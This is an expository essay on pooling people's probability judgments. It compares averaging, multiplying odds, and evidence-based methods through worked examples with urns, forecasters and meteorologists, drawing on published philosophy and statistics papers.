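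So the rule is only as accurate as your estimate of the default. In the thunderstorm case, reports of 0.1 and 0.2 combine to give 0.20 if the default was 0.1, but 0.73 if it was 0.01. Errors in the default matter more as the number of people grows, because the default enters once for each extra report. Ten independent reports of 0.9 give near certainty if the default was 0.8, but about 0.01 if it was 0.95.

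Someone who doesn't know the default forecast may still do best to average. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. In one of their models, each expert sees one random number and forecasts the total of all the numbers. Say there are two experts, each number is 10 on average, and the experts see 11 and 12. Each adds 10 for the number she hasn't seen, so they forecast 21 and 22. If you know that the default forecast was 20, you can add the two forecasts and subtract 20, which gives the exact total of 23. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if you know everything about the set-up except that average of 10, you can't guarantee a better result than the mean of the forecasts, 21.5.

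They also looked at a much broader class of cases, in which each further signal tends to add less than the one before. They scored each method by how much it reduces the default forecast's squared error, as a share of the reduction achieved by someone who has all the signals. With two experts, averaging guarantees about 71% of that reduction, the most any method can guarantee without knowing the default. When the default is known, moving the average away from it guarantees 76%, which is also the most possible. These are worst-case figures, so they don't measure how much knowing the default helps in a typical case.

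### When only the others went to look

Suppose two friends both have a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny. One then studies satellite images and raises her credence to 0.9, while the other learns nothing new. He should adopt her credence, because she knows everything he knows and more. The rule gives the same result. His report equals the default, so the new odds are 4 × 9 / 4 = 9, a credence of 0.9. Averaging would put them both at 0.85.

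In Easwaran and colleagues' terms, he treats her as an expert, meaning that he adopts her credence when he learns it. Philosophers have defended the same kind of deference to objective chances and to one's own future credences. Deferring to her this way requires that she have all his evidence. If he had talked to a lifeguard while she was out, her 0.9 would not be based on that conversation, and he would have to combine the two reports.

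If two people went to look, the one who stayed at home should often go further than either of them. In another of their examples, three people agree on a credence of 0.7, and two of them go out and independently collect evidence. Both return with 0.8. Each has moved from odds of 7:3 to 4:1, so each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12/7. The person at home multiplies her own odds by both:

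$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{12}{7} \times \frac{12}{7} \approx 6.86$$

Her new credence is about 0.87. She would have accepted 0.8 from either one alone, but she now has more evidence than either of them had on the way home.

Suppose you plan to adopt an expert's forecast when you hear only one, and to average the forecasts when you hear both. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, showed that this policy conflicts with the axioms of probability unless you are certain that the experts will issue identical forecasts. To see why, take the highest forecast that either expert ever gives, say 0.8. If you hear 0.8 from the first expert, you adopt it. The second expert will say 0.8 or something lower, so averaging can lower your credence but never raise it. But if you expect your credence to fall on balance, it is already too high. For 0.8 to be right now, a second report of 0.8 would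 have to raise your credence further, to offset the times when the second expert's report lowers it. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extended the result to a larger class of pooling methods. One way out they consider is to use methods that can give a credence outside the range of the forecasts, as the product rule does.

### Two outcomes or three

The product rule assumes that all possible answers start with equal probabilities unless you specify others, so the default depends on how you list the answers. For Saturday's weather, sun starts at 1/2 if the options are sunny and not sunny, but at 1/3 if they are sunny, cloudy and rainy.

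Easwaran and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, so you give each day a credence of about 1/365. Alice tells you it is either April 8 or April 9, and she gives each a credence of 0.5. If you list only two possibilities, April 8 and any other day, the rule treats her 0.5 as no evidence and leaves you at 1/365. If you list all 365 days, you correctly end up with 0.5 for each of her two dates. You can also get 0.5 for April 8 from the shorter list if you divide her odds by the right default odds, 1:364.

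Correcting the default does not always completely remove the error from shortening a list. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an example by Alex Mennen in which three experts assess outcomes A, B and C. The first gives them relative odds of 2:1:1, the second 1:2:1 and the third 1:1:2. If the default was 1/3 for each outcome, multiplying over the full list leaves every outcome at 1/3, since each expert favours a different one. If you shorten the list to A and not-A, the experts' odds for A are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3. With an even default, the rule then gives A a credence of 0.10. With the correct default of 1/3, it gives about 0.31, which is much closer to 1/3 but still wrong. Averaging the log-odds also gives different answers, 0.333 for the full list and about 0.325 for the short one.

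Shortening the list loses information because the probability of the evidence if A is false depends on how you divide your credence between B and C. A commenter on the post gives a simpler example, a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Suppose your credence that the coin is fair is 1/2, and then it lands heads. You should become less confident that it is fair if the only alternative you considered was a two-headed coin, but certain that it is fair if the only alternative was a two-tailed one. Two people can start with the same credence in a claim, see the same evidence, and correctly move in opposite directions.

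Multiplying credences can cause problems when there are more than two possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a hiker who sees a distant tree in the company of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. For beech, elm, fir and spruce, her credences are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and his are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If she multiplies over all four trees, she will think a fir is more likely than a spruce, because of a distinction she doubts Putnam can make. So she groups the trees into deciduous and coniferous, which she trusts him to tell apart, and multiplies over the groups instead. This raises her credence in "deciduous" from 0.7 to 0.78. She then splits each group's new total in the same proportions as before, which gives about 0.67 for beech, 0.11 for elm, 0.07 for fir and 0.15 for spruce.

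For cases like this one, Easwaran and colleagues say you should multiply over the groups if you think the other person's credences respond only to which group contains the truth, not to which member of the group is true. This test helps only if you know what the other person can tell apart. They also admit that they can't solve the older problem of which starting probabilities to give the items on a list. If you split one of two equally likely possibilities in half, you could reset all three to 1/3, or you could leave the unsplit one at 1/2 and give the new pieces 1/4 each. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* runs into a similar problem. Grouping outcomes is harmless if the evidence was equally likely under each of them, but you can always divide an outcome in a way that breaks this condition, for instance according to what the evidence turned out to be. So the rule doesn't determine which list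 to use, and you have to choose one based on what you know about the question and the other person.

### Starting from different defaults

So far both people have agreed on the default. Now suppose a local and a visitor are discussing the beach, and the local's default is 0.8 while the visitor's is 0.5. Each looks for evidence separately, and both report 0.9. The local has moved from odds of 4 to odds of 9, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The visitor has moved from odds of 1 to odds of 9, so his evidence has a ratio of 9 and is much stronger than hers, even though they report the same number.

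How they should update depends on why their defaults differ. If the visitor doesn't know the local climate, the 80% figure is part of the local's private evidence. Their shared default is then 0.5, and both should move to odds of 81:1, or about 0.99. If they have the same background information but interpret it differently, each should multiply their own odds by the other's likelihood ratio. The local ends at 9 × 9 = 81, or about 0.99, and the visitor at 9 × 2.25 = 20.25, or about 0.95. They still disagree after using all the same evidence. If each had wrongly assumed that the other shared their default, their answers would have been swapped, with the local at 0.95 and the visitor at 0.99.

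The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people never disagree in this second way, because any difference between their beliefs must come from different information, including everything they have experienced since birth. Dietrich doubts this because some experiences, such as hearing a sound for the first time, involve something the person had no concept of beforehand, so she can't have reached her new beliefs about it by updating old ones.

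If the local and the visitor need a single number to act on, Dietrich suggests they first agree on a compromise default and then multiply its odds by both likelihood ratios. Averaging is much easier to defend for defaults, because they contain no private evidence that it could dilute. He favours averaging on the log-odds scale, so that news they both receive has the same effect whether it arrives before or after they compromise. The compromise between odds of 4 and 1 is 2, and the final odds are 2 × 2.25 × 9 = 40.5, a credence of about 0.98. His derivation requires the group to accept each member's own judgment of how strong her evidence is.

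A person's default can also be too high because of bias. Easwaran and colleagues describe two fans of the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team, one of whom thinks the other is too optimistic about tonight's game, so she treats a report of 0.6 from him as no news. If she is at 0.5 and he reports 0.8, she divides his odds of 4 by 1.5 and moves to about 0.73. She would get the same result by taking his report at face value and adding an imaginary third fan with a credence of 0.4.

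All these corrections require you to know the other person's default, and often you don't. The visitor's 0.9 is strong evidence for sun if his default was 0.5, but evidence against it if he comes from a desert town and started at 0.95. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) models people who can't observe each other's starting beliefs and have to choose whose opinion to hear, trading off how well informed someone is against how well they know that person's starting belief. Each opinion they hear also tells them something about where that person started, which makes the person's later opinions easier to interpret.

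## Draws from an urn

An urn holds white and blue balls in a proportion that neither Ann nor Ben knows, and at the start both think that every proportion is equally likely. Each privately draws one ball, looks at it and puts it back. Both balls are white, so each person reports a credence of 2/3 that the next ball will be white.

Their default credence was 1/2, so dividing it out changes nothing. The product-of-odds rule multiplies 2:1 by 2:1, which gives 4:1, a credence of 4/5. Someone who had seen both balls would have a credence of 3/4, so the rule's result is too high, even though the two draws were separate and nobody counted any evidence twice.

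### From draws to credences

You can get these fractions without calculus by picturing the urn's unknown proportion of white balls as a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each draw is another random point, which counts as white if it lands to the left of the first one. If the proportion is 0.7, a draw lands to its left 70% of the time. Two draws are both white if the proportion's point is the rightmost of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. The probability that one draw is white is 1/2, and the probability that three draws are all white is 1/4. So the chance of a second white ball after one white ball is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and the chance of a third after two is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4.

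For longer sequences it is easier to keep track of a whole curve. Call the proportion of white balls $\theta$. Ann starts with a flat curve over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each white ball she sees multiplies the height of the curve at $\theta$ by $\theta$, and each blue ball multiplies it by $1-\theta$. After $r$ white and $b$ blue balls, the height is proportional to $\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{b}$. Her credence that the next ball is white is the mean of this curve:

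$$P(\text{next ball white}) = \frac{r+1}{r+b+2}$$

Statisticians call curves of this family beta distributions. The curve beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) has a height proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The flat curve is beta(1, 1). To update, you add 1 to $\alpha$ for each white ball and 1 to $\beta$ for each blue one, so the flat curve works as if everyone had already seen one ball of each colour. Ann's single white ball takes her to beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3. The set-up is called the beta-binomial model because, for any fixed $\theta$, the number of white balls in a given number of draws follows a binomial distribution.

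Multiplying the odds fails here because the rule needs the draws to be independent given the colour of the next ball, and they are independent only given the proportion of white balls in the urn. If the next ball is white, the urn probably contains a lot of white balls, and then Ann's drawing white makes it more likely that Ben did too. The chance that both drew white is 1/2 if the next ball is white, while multiplying their separate chances would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the next ball is blue, the chance is 1/6, not 1/9. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 3, not 4, which gives the credence of 3/4.

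Suppose instead that someone had already drawn the next ball from the urn, and that Ann and Ben had each glimpsed it in bad light. Their signals would then be about that ball, and multiplying the odds would be right as long as their errors were independent. The two doctors were in this position, since each had evidence about one particular dose.

### The weight behind a report

With one draw each, the mistake is only the difference between 0.80 and 0.75, but it is much more serious when people have seen many draws. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who both report 10%, each with a curve of beta(100, 900), which amounts to about a thousand draws. If they saw different draws, together they have seen about two thousand, about a tenth of them white, so their credence should stay at about 10%. Multiplying the odds of the two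 reports gives 1/9 × 1/9, a credence of about 1%.

If both people start from the flat curve and each sees $m$ separate draws, the exact answer depends only on $m$ and on the average of their reports, $a$:

$$\text{combined credence} = a + \frac{a - \tfrac12}{m+1}$$

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, give an equivalent formula. The correct credence is always a little further from 1/2 than the average is, but the difference shrinks as the number of draws grows. For two reports of 10%:

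| Draws behind each report | White balls among them | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.079 |
| 98 | 9 | 0.096 |
| 998 | 99 | 0.0996 |

The product-of-odds answer of 0.012 doesn't appear anywhere in this table and would not appear in a longer one.

So a report of 10% leaves out the weight of the evidence behind it, which Ann needs to know. The philosopher James M. Joyce describes weight as how much relevant information the data contain, regardless of which conclusion they support. Babic and colleagues, who quote him, call it resilience and measure it by the sum $\alpha+\beta$.

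Two people can have the same credence with very different weights of evidence behind it. Someone with beta(2, 2) and someone with beta(100, 100) both have a credence of 0.5 that the next ball is white. The first is 95% sure only that the proportion of white balls lies between about 0.1 and 0.9, while the second is 95% sure that it lies between 0.43 and 0.57. The person with less evidence will also move more in response to the same new draws. If people at beta(1, 1) and beta(10, 10) each see six white balls in ten draws, the first moves from 0.5 to 0.58 and the second to 0.53.

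Weight matters most when the reports differ. Suppose Ann has seen 100 draws with 30 white balls, and Ben has seen 10 other draws with 8 white. She reports 0.30 and he reports 0.75. Together they have seen 38 white balls in 110 draws, so both should move to 39/112, or about 0.35. Averaging their reports gives 0.53, and multiplying the odds gives 0.57. Both methods give Ben's 10 draws at least as much weight as Ann's 100, because neither takes into account the evidence behind each report.

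### A coin with a limited bias

Multiplying odds can even produce a credence that both people know is too high. Easwaran and colleagues describe an urn of coins, some fair and some with a 2/3 chance of heads. Two people draw one coin together, and each has separate evidence about which kind it is. Both have a credence of 0.6 that it will land heads when tossed. Multiplying their odds gives a credence of 0.69, but both know that no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 2/3.

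Easwaran and colleagues solve this by applying the rule to the kind of coin rather than the toss. If someone has a credence of $x$ that the coin is biased, her credence in heads is $\tfrac23x + \tfrac12(1-x)$, so a report of 0.6 means $x$ is also 0.6. Multiplying the odds for the biased coin raises $x$ to about 0.69, which puts the credence in heads at about 0.62. (They print 0.63, which seems to be a slip.) Ten people who all report 0.6 on separate evidence would bring the credence in heads to 0.664, and no number of such reports could raise it above 2/3.

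This works because each person's evidence is about the coin. Once you know which kind of coin it is, also knowing the result of the toss doesn't help you predict what either person reported. Multiplying over all four combinations of coin and result doesn't help, because it gives a credence in heads of 0.71, which is even worse than ignoring the coins altogether.

### Counting every draw once

Babic and colleagues generalize the urn example into a procedure they call the evidence-first method. You work out the evidence behind each credence, pool it, and then derive a new credence from the pooled evidence, rather than combining the two credences directly. They credit the decision analyst Robert Clemen with a similar proposal from 1987.

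Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two reports, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the weights behind them, counting the imaginary balls in the starting curve as well as the real draws. Person 1 then has $p_1n_1$ white balls to her name and person 2 has $p_2n_2$. Some of these are the same balls. Let $w$ be the number of white balls that appear in both counts and $b$ the number of blue ones, again including the imaginary balls. The pooled credence is

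$$p^{*} = \frac{p_1 n_1 + p_2 n_2 - w}{n_1 + n_2 - w - b}$$

Ann and Ben have each drawn one white ball. Counting the imaginary pair, one of which is white, each has two white balls out of three. They share only the imaginary pair, so the formula subtracts it once from their combined counts and gives (2 + 2 − 1)/(3 + 3 − 2) = 3/4.

In the worked example, Ahmed and Beatrice are on a hiring committee at Netflix. They are considering a television series developer and need the probability that her next show will succeed. Company policy is to start every candidate from the flat curve. Ahmed reports 0.7 and Beatrice reports 0.3. Averaging gives 0.5, and so does multiplying the odds.

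They then explain what they know. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, of which six succeeded and two failed. Beatrice also knows eight, of which two succeeded and six failed. When they compare lists, they find two shows in common, both of which failed.

| | Ahmed | Beatrice | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting curve (successes, failures) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Successes only one of them knew | 6 | 2 | 8 |
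| Failures only one of them knew | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Failures both knew | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total successes | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Total failures | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Credence in success | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5625 |

Two of the 16 shows are shared, so there are 14 different shows, with eight successes and six failures. Adding the imaginary success and failure from the starting curve gives 9/16, or 0.5625. This is higher than 0.5, the average of the two reports, because the average counts the two shared failures twice. If the shared shows had been successes, the same reports of 0.7 and 0.3 would have given 7/16, or about 0.44. With no shared shows, the answer would have been exactly 0.5.

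The pooled total also determines how much the committee should react to later evidence. If Ahmed and Beatrice watch three more of her shows together and all three fail, their credence drops from 0.56 to 9/19, or about 0.47. If all the counts had been twice as large, it would have dropped only to 0.51. Because the method only adds up counts, they get the same result whether they pool their evidence before or after watching the new shows. Averaging doesn't have this property, as the example of the two coin tosses showed.

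Subtracting the starting curve prevents two people who know nothing from becoming more confident just by meeting. Each brings a beta(1, 1), and without the subtraction, adding these would give beta(2, 2), which leans towards proportions near one half. Babic and colleagues insist that two people who know nothing should still know nothing after combining their views.

Deciding what belongs to the starting curve is harder. In another of their examples, two people arrive at a circus with curves of beta(7, 3) and beta(3, 7), because each has already watched eight draws at a different circus. Together they then watch two white and two blue balls being drawn. They had not shared their earlier draws, so the method counts those in full, and the result is beta(11, 11). This gives a draw at another circus the same weight as a draw at this one, though the two people know only that circuses keep similar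 odds. A more cautious person would give the earlier draws less weight, but the method has no rule for how much less.

### Limits when the overlap is unknown

Often nobody can list the shows. The analyst may have left the company or forgotten what convinced her. Babic and colleagues suggest running the method in reverse to find which pooled credences could have come from some history of evidence.

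They assume that both reports have the same weight $n$, and they take $p_1$ to be the lower report. The pooled credence is lowest if the two people share as many white balls as possible and no blue ones. They can't share more than the $p_1n$ white balls that the first person has, and putting this number into the formula gives $p_2/(2-p_1)$. The pooled credence is highest if they share as many blue balls as possible and no white ones, which gives $(p_1+p_2)/(1+p_2)$. So

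$$\frac{p_2}{2-p_1} < p^{*} < \frac{p_1+p_2}{1+p_2}$$

| Reports | Lower limit | Upper limit | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

The limits are widest when both reports are near 0.5, and they narrow as the reports approach 0 or 1. Two people who report the same credence may still have to change it. If both report 0.5 after seeing the same white balls but different black ones, the pooled credence is close to 1/3.

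These limits apply only to evidence that resembles draws. Babic and colleagues also describe three executives, the heads of marketing, finance and operations, who each independently give their company a 97% chance of breaking even next year. Babic and colleagues argue that the group, like Christensen's two doctors, should become more confident. But if two of these reports came from draws, the pooled credence could not exceed 0.985, whereas the doctors reached 0.9987 from almost the same numbers. Choosing between these figures requires knowing whether the executives were reasoning from how often companies like theirs break even or from separate facts about this company's prospects next year.

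The assumption of equal weight also matters a lot. When Ann had seen 100 draws and Ben 10, they reported 0.30 and 0.75. The formula put the pooled credence between 0.44 and 0.60, but the correct answer was 0.35. Babic and colleagues say you should estimate the weights first, and assume they are equal only if you have no information about them. Still, people who know nothing about the overlap in their evidence will often know little about its weight, and in that case these limits are too narrow.

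### Multiplying whole distributions

Multiplication gives the right answer for the urn if Ann and Ben multiply their whole curves rather than their credences about the next ball. After each sees one white ball, each has a curve whose height at $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta$. The product is proportional to $\theta^2$, which is the beta(3, 1) curve, with a mean of 3/4. Someone who had seen both balls would have the same curve.

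Dietrich proved the general result in 2010, and Pettigrew and Weisberg later gave a simpler way to see why it holds. Let $E$ be Ann's evidence and $F$ Ben's, and let $P$ and $Q$ be their credences. By Bayes' rule, Ann's curve after seeing $E$ is her starting curve multiplied by the probability of $E$ at each value of $\theta$. If she divides Ben's present curve by his starting curve, she is left with the probability of $F$ at each value of $\theta$, up to a constant. Multiplying the two gives

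$$P(\theta \mid E) \times \frac{Q(\theta \mid F)}{Q(\theta)} \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(E \mid \theta)\,P(F \mid \theta) \;\propto\; P(\theta \mid E, F)$$

Ann now has the credences she would have if she had seen Ben's evidence herself. If Ben started from the flat curve, the division makes no difference, so she can just multiply.

The derivation assumes that Ann and Ben agree on how probable $F$ is for each value of $\theta$, which is easy if $\theta$ is an objective chance, because the chance determines that probability. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once $\theta$ is fixed, as separate draws are. Dietrich covers overlapping evidence too, but the formula is more complicated.

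Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate the result with two people who privately toss the same coin 20 times each. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. If they average their credence curves for the coin's bias, they get a curve with humps near 1/4 and 3/4 and very little in between. If they multiply the curves, they get a single hump around 1/2, as they should after 20 heads in 40 tosses. Both methods give a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. If it does, the credence in heads on the following toss rises to 0.62 with the averaged curve, because the extra head is evidence for the higher bias, but only to 0.51 with the multiplied curve.

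Having the whole curve also lets Ann and Ben answer other questions about the urn. Suppose each has seen ten separate draws, six of them white. Each has a credence of 0.58 that the next ball is white and 0.73 that *most* of the balls are white. After they multiply their curves, the first credence barely changes, to 0.59, but the second rises to 0.81. If they instead combined their two credences of 0.73 by multiplying the odds, they would get 0.87, which is too high. That method treats the draws as independent given that most of the balls are white, but they aren't, because the share of white balls could still be 51% or 99%.

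Few people could describe a curve over every possible proportion, but for an urn and a known starting curve, two numbers are enough to convey it. If Ben says "0.1, from about a thousand draws", Ann can work out his counts and therefore his whole curve.

If Ann doesn't know Ben's starting curve, she can still multiply, but the result then includes his starting opinion as well as his evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people with no data. One expects high chances and has the curve beta(2, 1), and the other expects low chances and has beta(1, 2). Multiplying gives beta(2, 2), as if they had pooled one white ball and one blue ball. Multiplying is reasonable if Ann thinks Ben had some insight worth about as much as a draw. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that she might think it is worth nothing, or so much that she should replace her own starting curve with his.

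Pettigrew and Weisberg also use the result against Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz's argument that there must be a single rational way to interpret any body of evidence. Dogramaci and Horowitz say that otherwise we would have little reason to press each other to be rational, since the benefit of doing so is that we can then rely on each other's conclusions. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that Ann can work out Ben's evidence from his conclusions whatever curve he started with, as long as she knows which one it was. A shared starting curve would be a convenient convention, like driving on the same side of the road, but that doesn't make it the only rational choice.

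The multiplying rule also becomes easier to motivate. Easwaran and colleagues showed that it matches Bayesian conditioning if you have certain expectations about your peer's reports. Pettigrew and Weisberg find that paper's numerical example mysterious and ask when anyone would have such expectations. They prove that expectations with the required ratios arise if you know that your peer started from an even credence and updated by Bayes' rule on data whose probabilities you both agree on.

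### When averaging is the Bayesian answer

With large, separate samples of equal size, the average is almost exactly right. If the samples differ in size, you need a weighted average. Ann's hundred draws and Ben's ten give a weighted average of about 0.35, which matches the correct answer to two decimal places. Babic and colleagues see this as a justification for giving more weight to people who know more, and the sample sizes determine the weights.

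The weighted average is exact for samples of any size when both people start from beta(0, 0), a limiting curve with no imaginary balls, and share no draws. But someone who starts there and sees a single white ball becomes certain that the next one will be white. It seems hard to justify reasoning this way about a real urn, so the result is more useful as an approximation for large samples.

Averaging becomes accurate for the urn only as disagreement disappears. If Ann and Ben have each seen a million draws, their reports will be very close to the true proportion, and therefore to each other. This fits Gallow's result that if you defer to each of two experts, you can average their credences only if you are certain they will agree. Someone who watches Ann and Ben draw equal numbers of balls would adopt either report on its own. When she hears both, she stays consistent by applying the small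 correction in the formula for $m$ draws, which moves her slightly beyond the average.

Forecasts of quantities behave in a similar way. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a result that Satopää and colleagues published in 2017. Suppose a river's height above or below its usual level is the sum of many independent influences, each normally distributed around zero. Each forecaster sees some of the influences and adds them up. The best combined forecast is exactly a weighted sum of the individual ones, but the weights usually add up to more than 1. If two forecasters are equally well informed and half of what each knows is shared, each gets a weight of 2/3. Forecasts of 3 cm and 6 cm above the usual level therefore combine to 6 cm, rather than their average of 4.5 cm. If the forecasters shared nothing, the combined forecast would be 9 cm. The weights fall to 1/2 each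 only if they share everything, and then they can't disagree. Neyman proves a related result for credences, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of log-odds.

Averaging can also be right when people disagree. Mulligan's formula, $c + \lambda(q-\mu)$, comes from a condition that Genest and Schervish imposed in 1985. Suppose Ann expects Ben's report to be $\mu$ on average but has no view about how his possible reports are spread around it. The average of her possible new credences, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her present credence, $c$. If Ben is equally likely to report 0.1 above $\mu$ or 0.1 below it, the two reports must move her credence by equal amounts in opposite directions. If he has a 1/3 chance of reporting 0.2 above and a 2/3 chance of reporting 0.1 below, the higher report must move her credence twice as far as the lower one. Genest and Schervish required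 a rule that meets this condition for every possible spread with average $\mu$. Only a straight line does, and $\lambda$ is its slope.

The urn example fits this formula. After drawing a white ball, Ann has a credence of 2/3. She gives Ben a 2/3 chance of drawing white and reporting 2/3, and a 1/3 chance of drawing blue and reporting 1/3, so the average report she expects is 5/9. The correct slope is 3/4. If Ben reports 2/3, her credence rises to 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 3/4, and if he reports 1/3, it falls to 1/2.

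The formula becomes a weighted average of the two credences only if $\mu = c$ and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The first condition means that Ann expects Ben's report to match her own credence on average. At the urn she doesn't expect this, because he hasn't seen her white ball and will probably be less confident than she is. She would expect it if he had seen her ball and then drawn some more. But if he also reported his credence exactly, $\lambda$ would be 1 and she should adopt his number. For the midpoint to be right, he must have her evidence and more, but make enough mistakes in turning it into a number that half of the variation in his reports comes from his own errors. Even then, the midpoint is right only for Ann. Ben already has all of her evidence, so he should move towards her number only as far as it helps him correct his own mistakes.

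## Two meteorologists with the same data

Two meteorologists are forecasting whether it will rain tomorrow. They have the same satellite images, pressure readings and computer models, and each combines calculation with comparison to similar past days. One reports a credence of 0.55 in rain and the other 0.45.

The two meteorologists have the same data, but the data are complicated, and each may have misjudged how strongly they point to rain. If the second meteorologist is competent, the first can therefore learn something from his judgment. It is a private signal about what the data support, although it adds no new information about the weather itself.

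### Judging what the data support

In a case adapted from Christensen, Easwaran and colleagues suppose that the data, properly weighed, support a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. Each meteorologist is 75% confident of having weighed them correctly. The first thinks they support 0.6, so her credence in rain is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. The second thinks they support 0.4, and the same calculation gives him 0.45.

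To combine their views, the meteorologists first apply the product-of-odds rule to the claim that the data support 0.6, then use the result to work out a credence in rain. Her odds for that claim are 3:1 and his are 1:3, which multiply to 1:1. Both should now think the data are equally likely to support 0.6 or 0.4, so their credence in rain should be 0.5. Averaging their credences in rain or multiplying their odds of rain would also give 0.5, as it would for any pair of equal and opposite reports.

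The methods give different results if both meteorologists report 0.55. Each then has odds of 3:1 that the data support 0.6, and the rule gives 9:1:

$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2+0.25^2}=0.9, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

Their credence in rain rises from 0.55 to 0.58. If they had multiplied the odds of rain directly, they would have got 0.599.

The difference is small for two people but grows quickly as more are added. A third independent report of 0.55 brings the correct answer to 0.593 and the direct one to 0.646. With ten such reports, the correct answer is just under 0.6 and the direct one is 0.88. Everyone knows that the data support at most 0.6, so agreement about how to read them can't justify a higher credence. The same kind of limit applied in the coin example, where the chance of heads was at most 2/3.

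The meteorologists also need to know how confident each of them is in their reading of the data, which their credences in rain don't reveal. Easwaran and colleagues describe a second way to arrive at reports of 0.55 and 0.45. The first meteorologist is a perfect judge of evidence and is certain that the data support exactly 0.55. The second has a credence of 1/3 that the data support 0.55 and 2/3 that they support 0.4, so he reports 0.45. When they compare views, the second should move to 0.55 and the first should not move. The same two reports led to 0.5 when both people were equally fallible.

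### When the data settle the answer

In Christensen's restaurant case, two friends also have the same data, the total on the bill. But the bill fully determines each diner's share, so if it supports $43, the share is $43. The friends therefore get the same result whether they apply the rule to what the bill supports or to what they owe. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that the friends' separate calculations count in full, as separate evidence would.

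Most data fall between the weather maps and the bill in how far they can settle a question. The table below varies only this, keeping each person 75% confident in her reading. In every row, two people independently favour the higher of the two possible readings.

| What the data support | Each person's credence | Both, applying the rule to what the data support | Both, applying the rule to the claim itself |
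|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.845 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A second person's independent analysis can remove most of the doubt about mistakes, but not the uncertainty that would remain even after a perfect reading of the data.

In the restaurant case, some wrong answers are much more believable than others. Suppose your friend is about 90% sure that each share is $385, and gives $44 and $386 a credence of 0.05 each. Because she gives those two figures the same credence, the product rule treats her report as equally likely whether the true share is $44 or $386. But you would be astonished to hear that report if the true share were $44. Easwaran and colleagues therefore recommend the rule only when the plausible answers lie close together, for example between $40 and $45.

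### Three kinds of independence

Two people can be independent in their evidence, their judgment or their opinions. Their evidence is independent if their private signals are conditionally independent, in the sense used so far. Their judgment is independent if, given what the data support, one person's mistake in weighing the data doesn't change the chance that the other makes the same mistake. Their opinions are independent if neither formed hers by listening to the other.

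The meteorologists have no independent evidence, but their judgments and opinions can still be independent. Doctors who rely on the same out-of-date table can have independent opinions without independent judgment, so showing that two people have never met is not enough to show that their judgments are independent.

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use a network of arrows from causes to effects to show how causes make opinions depend on each other. They rely on the Common Cause Principle, under which two things that don't affect each other are independent once you hold all their common causes fixed. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if you already know that he is innocent, hearing one juror say so makes it more likely that the day is sunny, and so that the next juror will say the same. The jurors' opinions are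 therefore still dependent when the truth is held fixed, because the weather also affects them.

The same thing happens with the two forecasts of rain. Today's weather affects both the data and whether it rains tomorrow, and the data affect both meteorologists. Suppose that before anyone looks, the data are equally likely to support 0.6 or 0.4. If you are told only that it will rain, each meteorologist has a 0.55 chance of reporting 0.55. If you then hear that the first reported 0.55, the chance that the second will do the same rises to 0.66, because the first report makes it more likely that the data support 0.6. If you also know what the data support, the first report doesn't change that chance. Multiplying the odds therefore gives the right probability for what the data support, but not for rain.

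### A shared textbook

Suppose both meteorologists learned from the same textbook how to weigh data. The textbook describes 13 of every 16 weather patterns well but is misleading about the other three. Its readers judge the data correctly 90% of the time when the pattern is well described, but only 10% when it is not. Overall, each meteorologist is still right 75% of the time.

If both now report 0.55, they are much more likely than before to have made the same mistake. The chance that two readers are both right is 0.66 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.16, so the odds that the data support 0.6 are about 4:1, down from 9:1. Their credence in rain should be about 0.56.

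Asking more readers hardly helps. About 900 out of a thousand will agree with each other whether or not the textbook is right about today's pattern, so their agreement isn't evidence that it is right. The majority is right 13 times out of 16, which gives a credence in rain of 0.5625 when the majority favours 0.6. This is lower than the 0.58 that two meteorologists with independent judgment reached.

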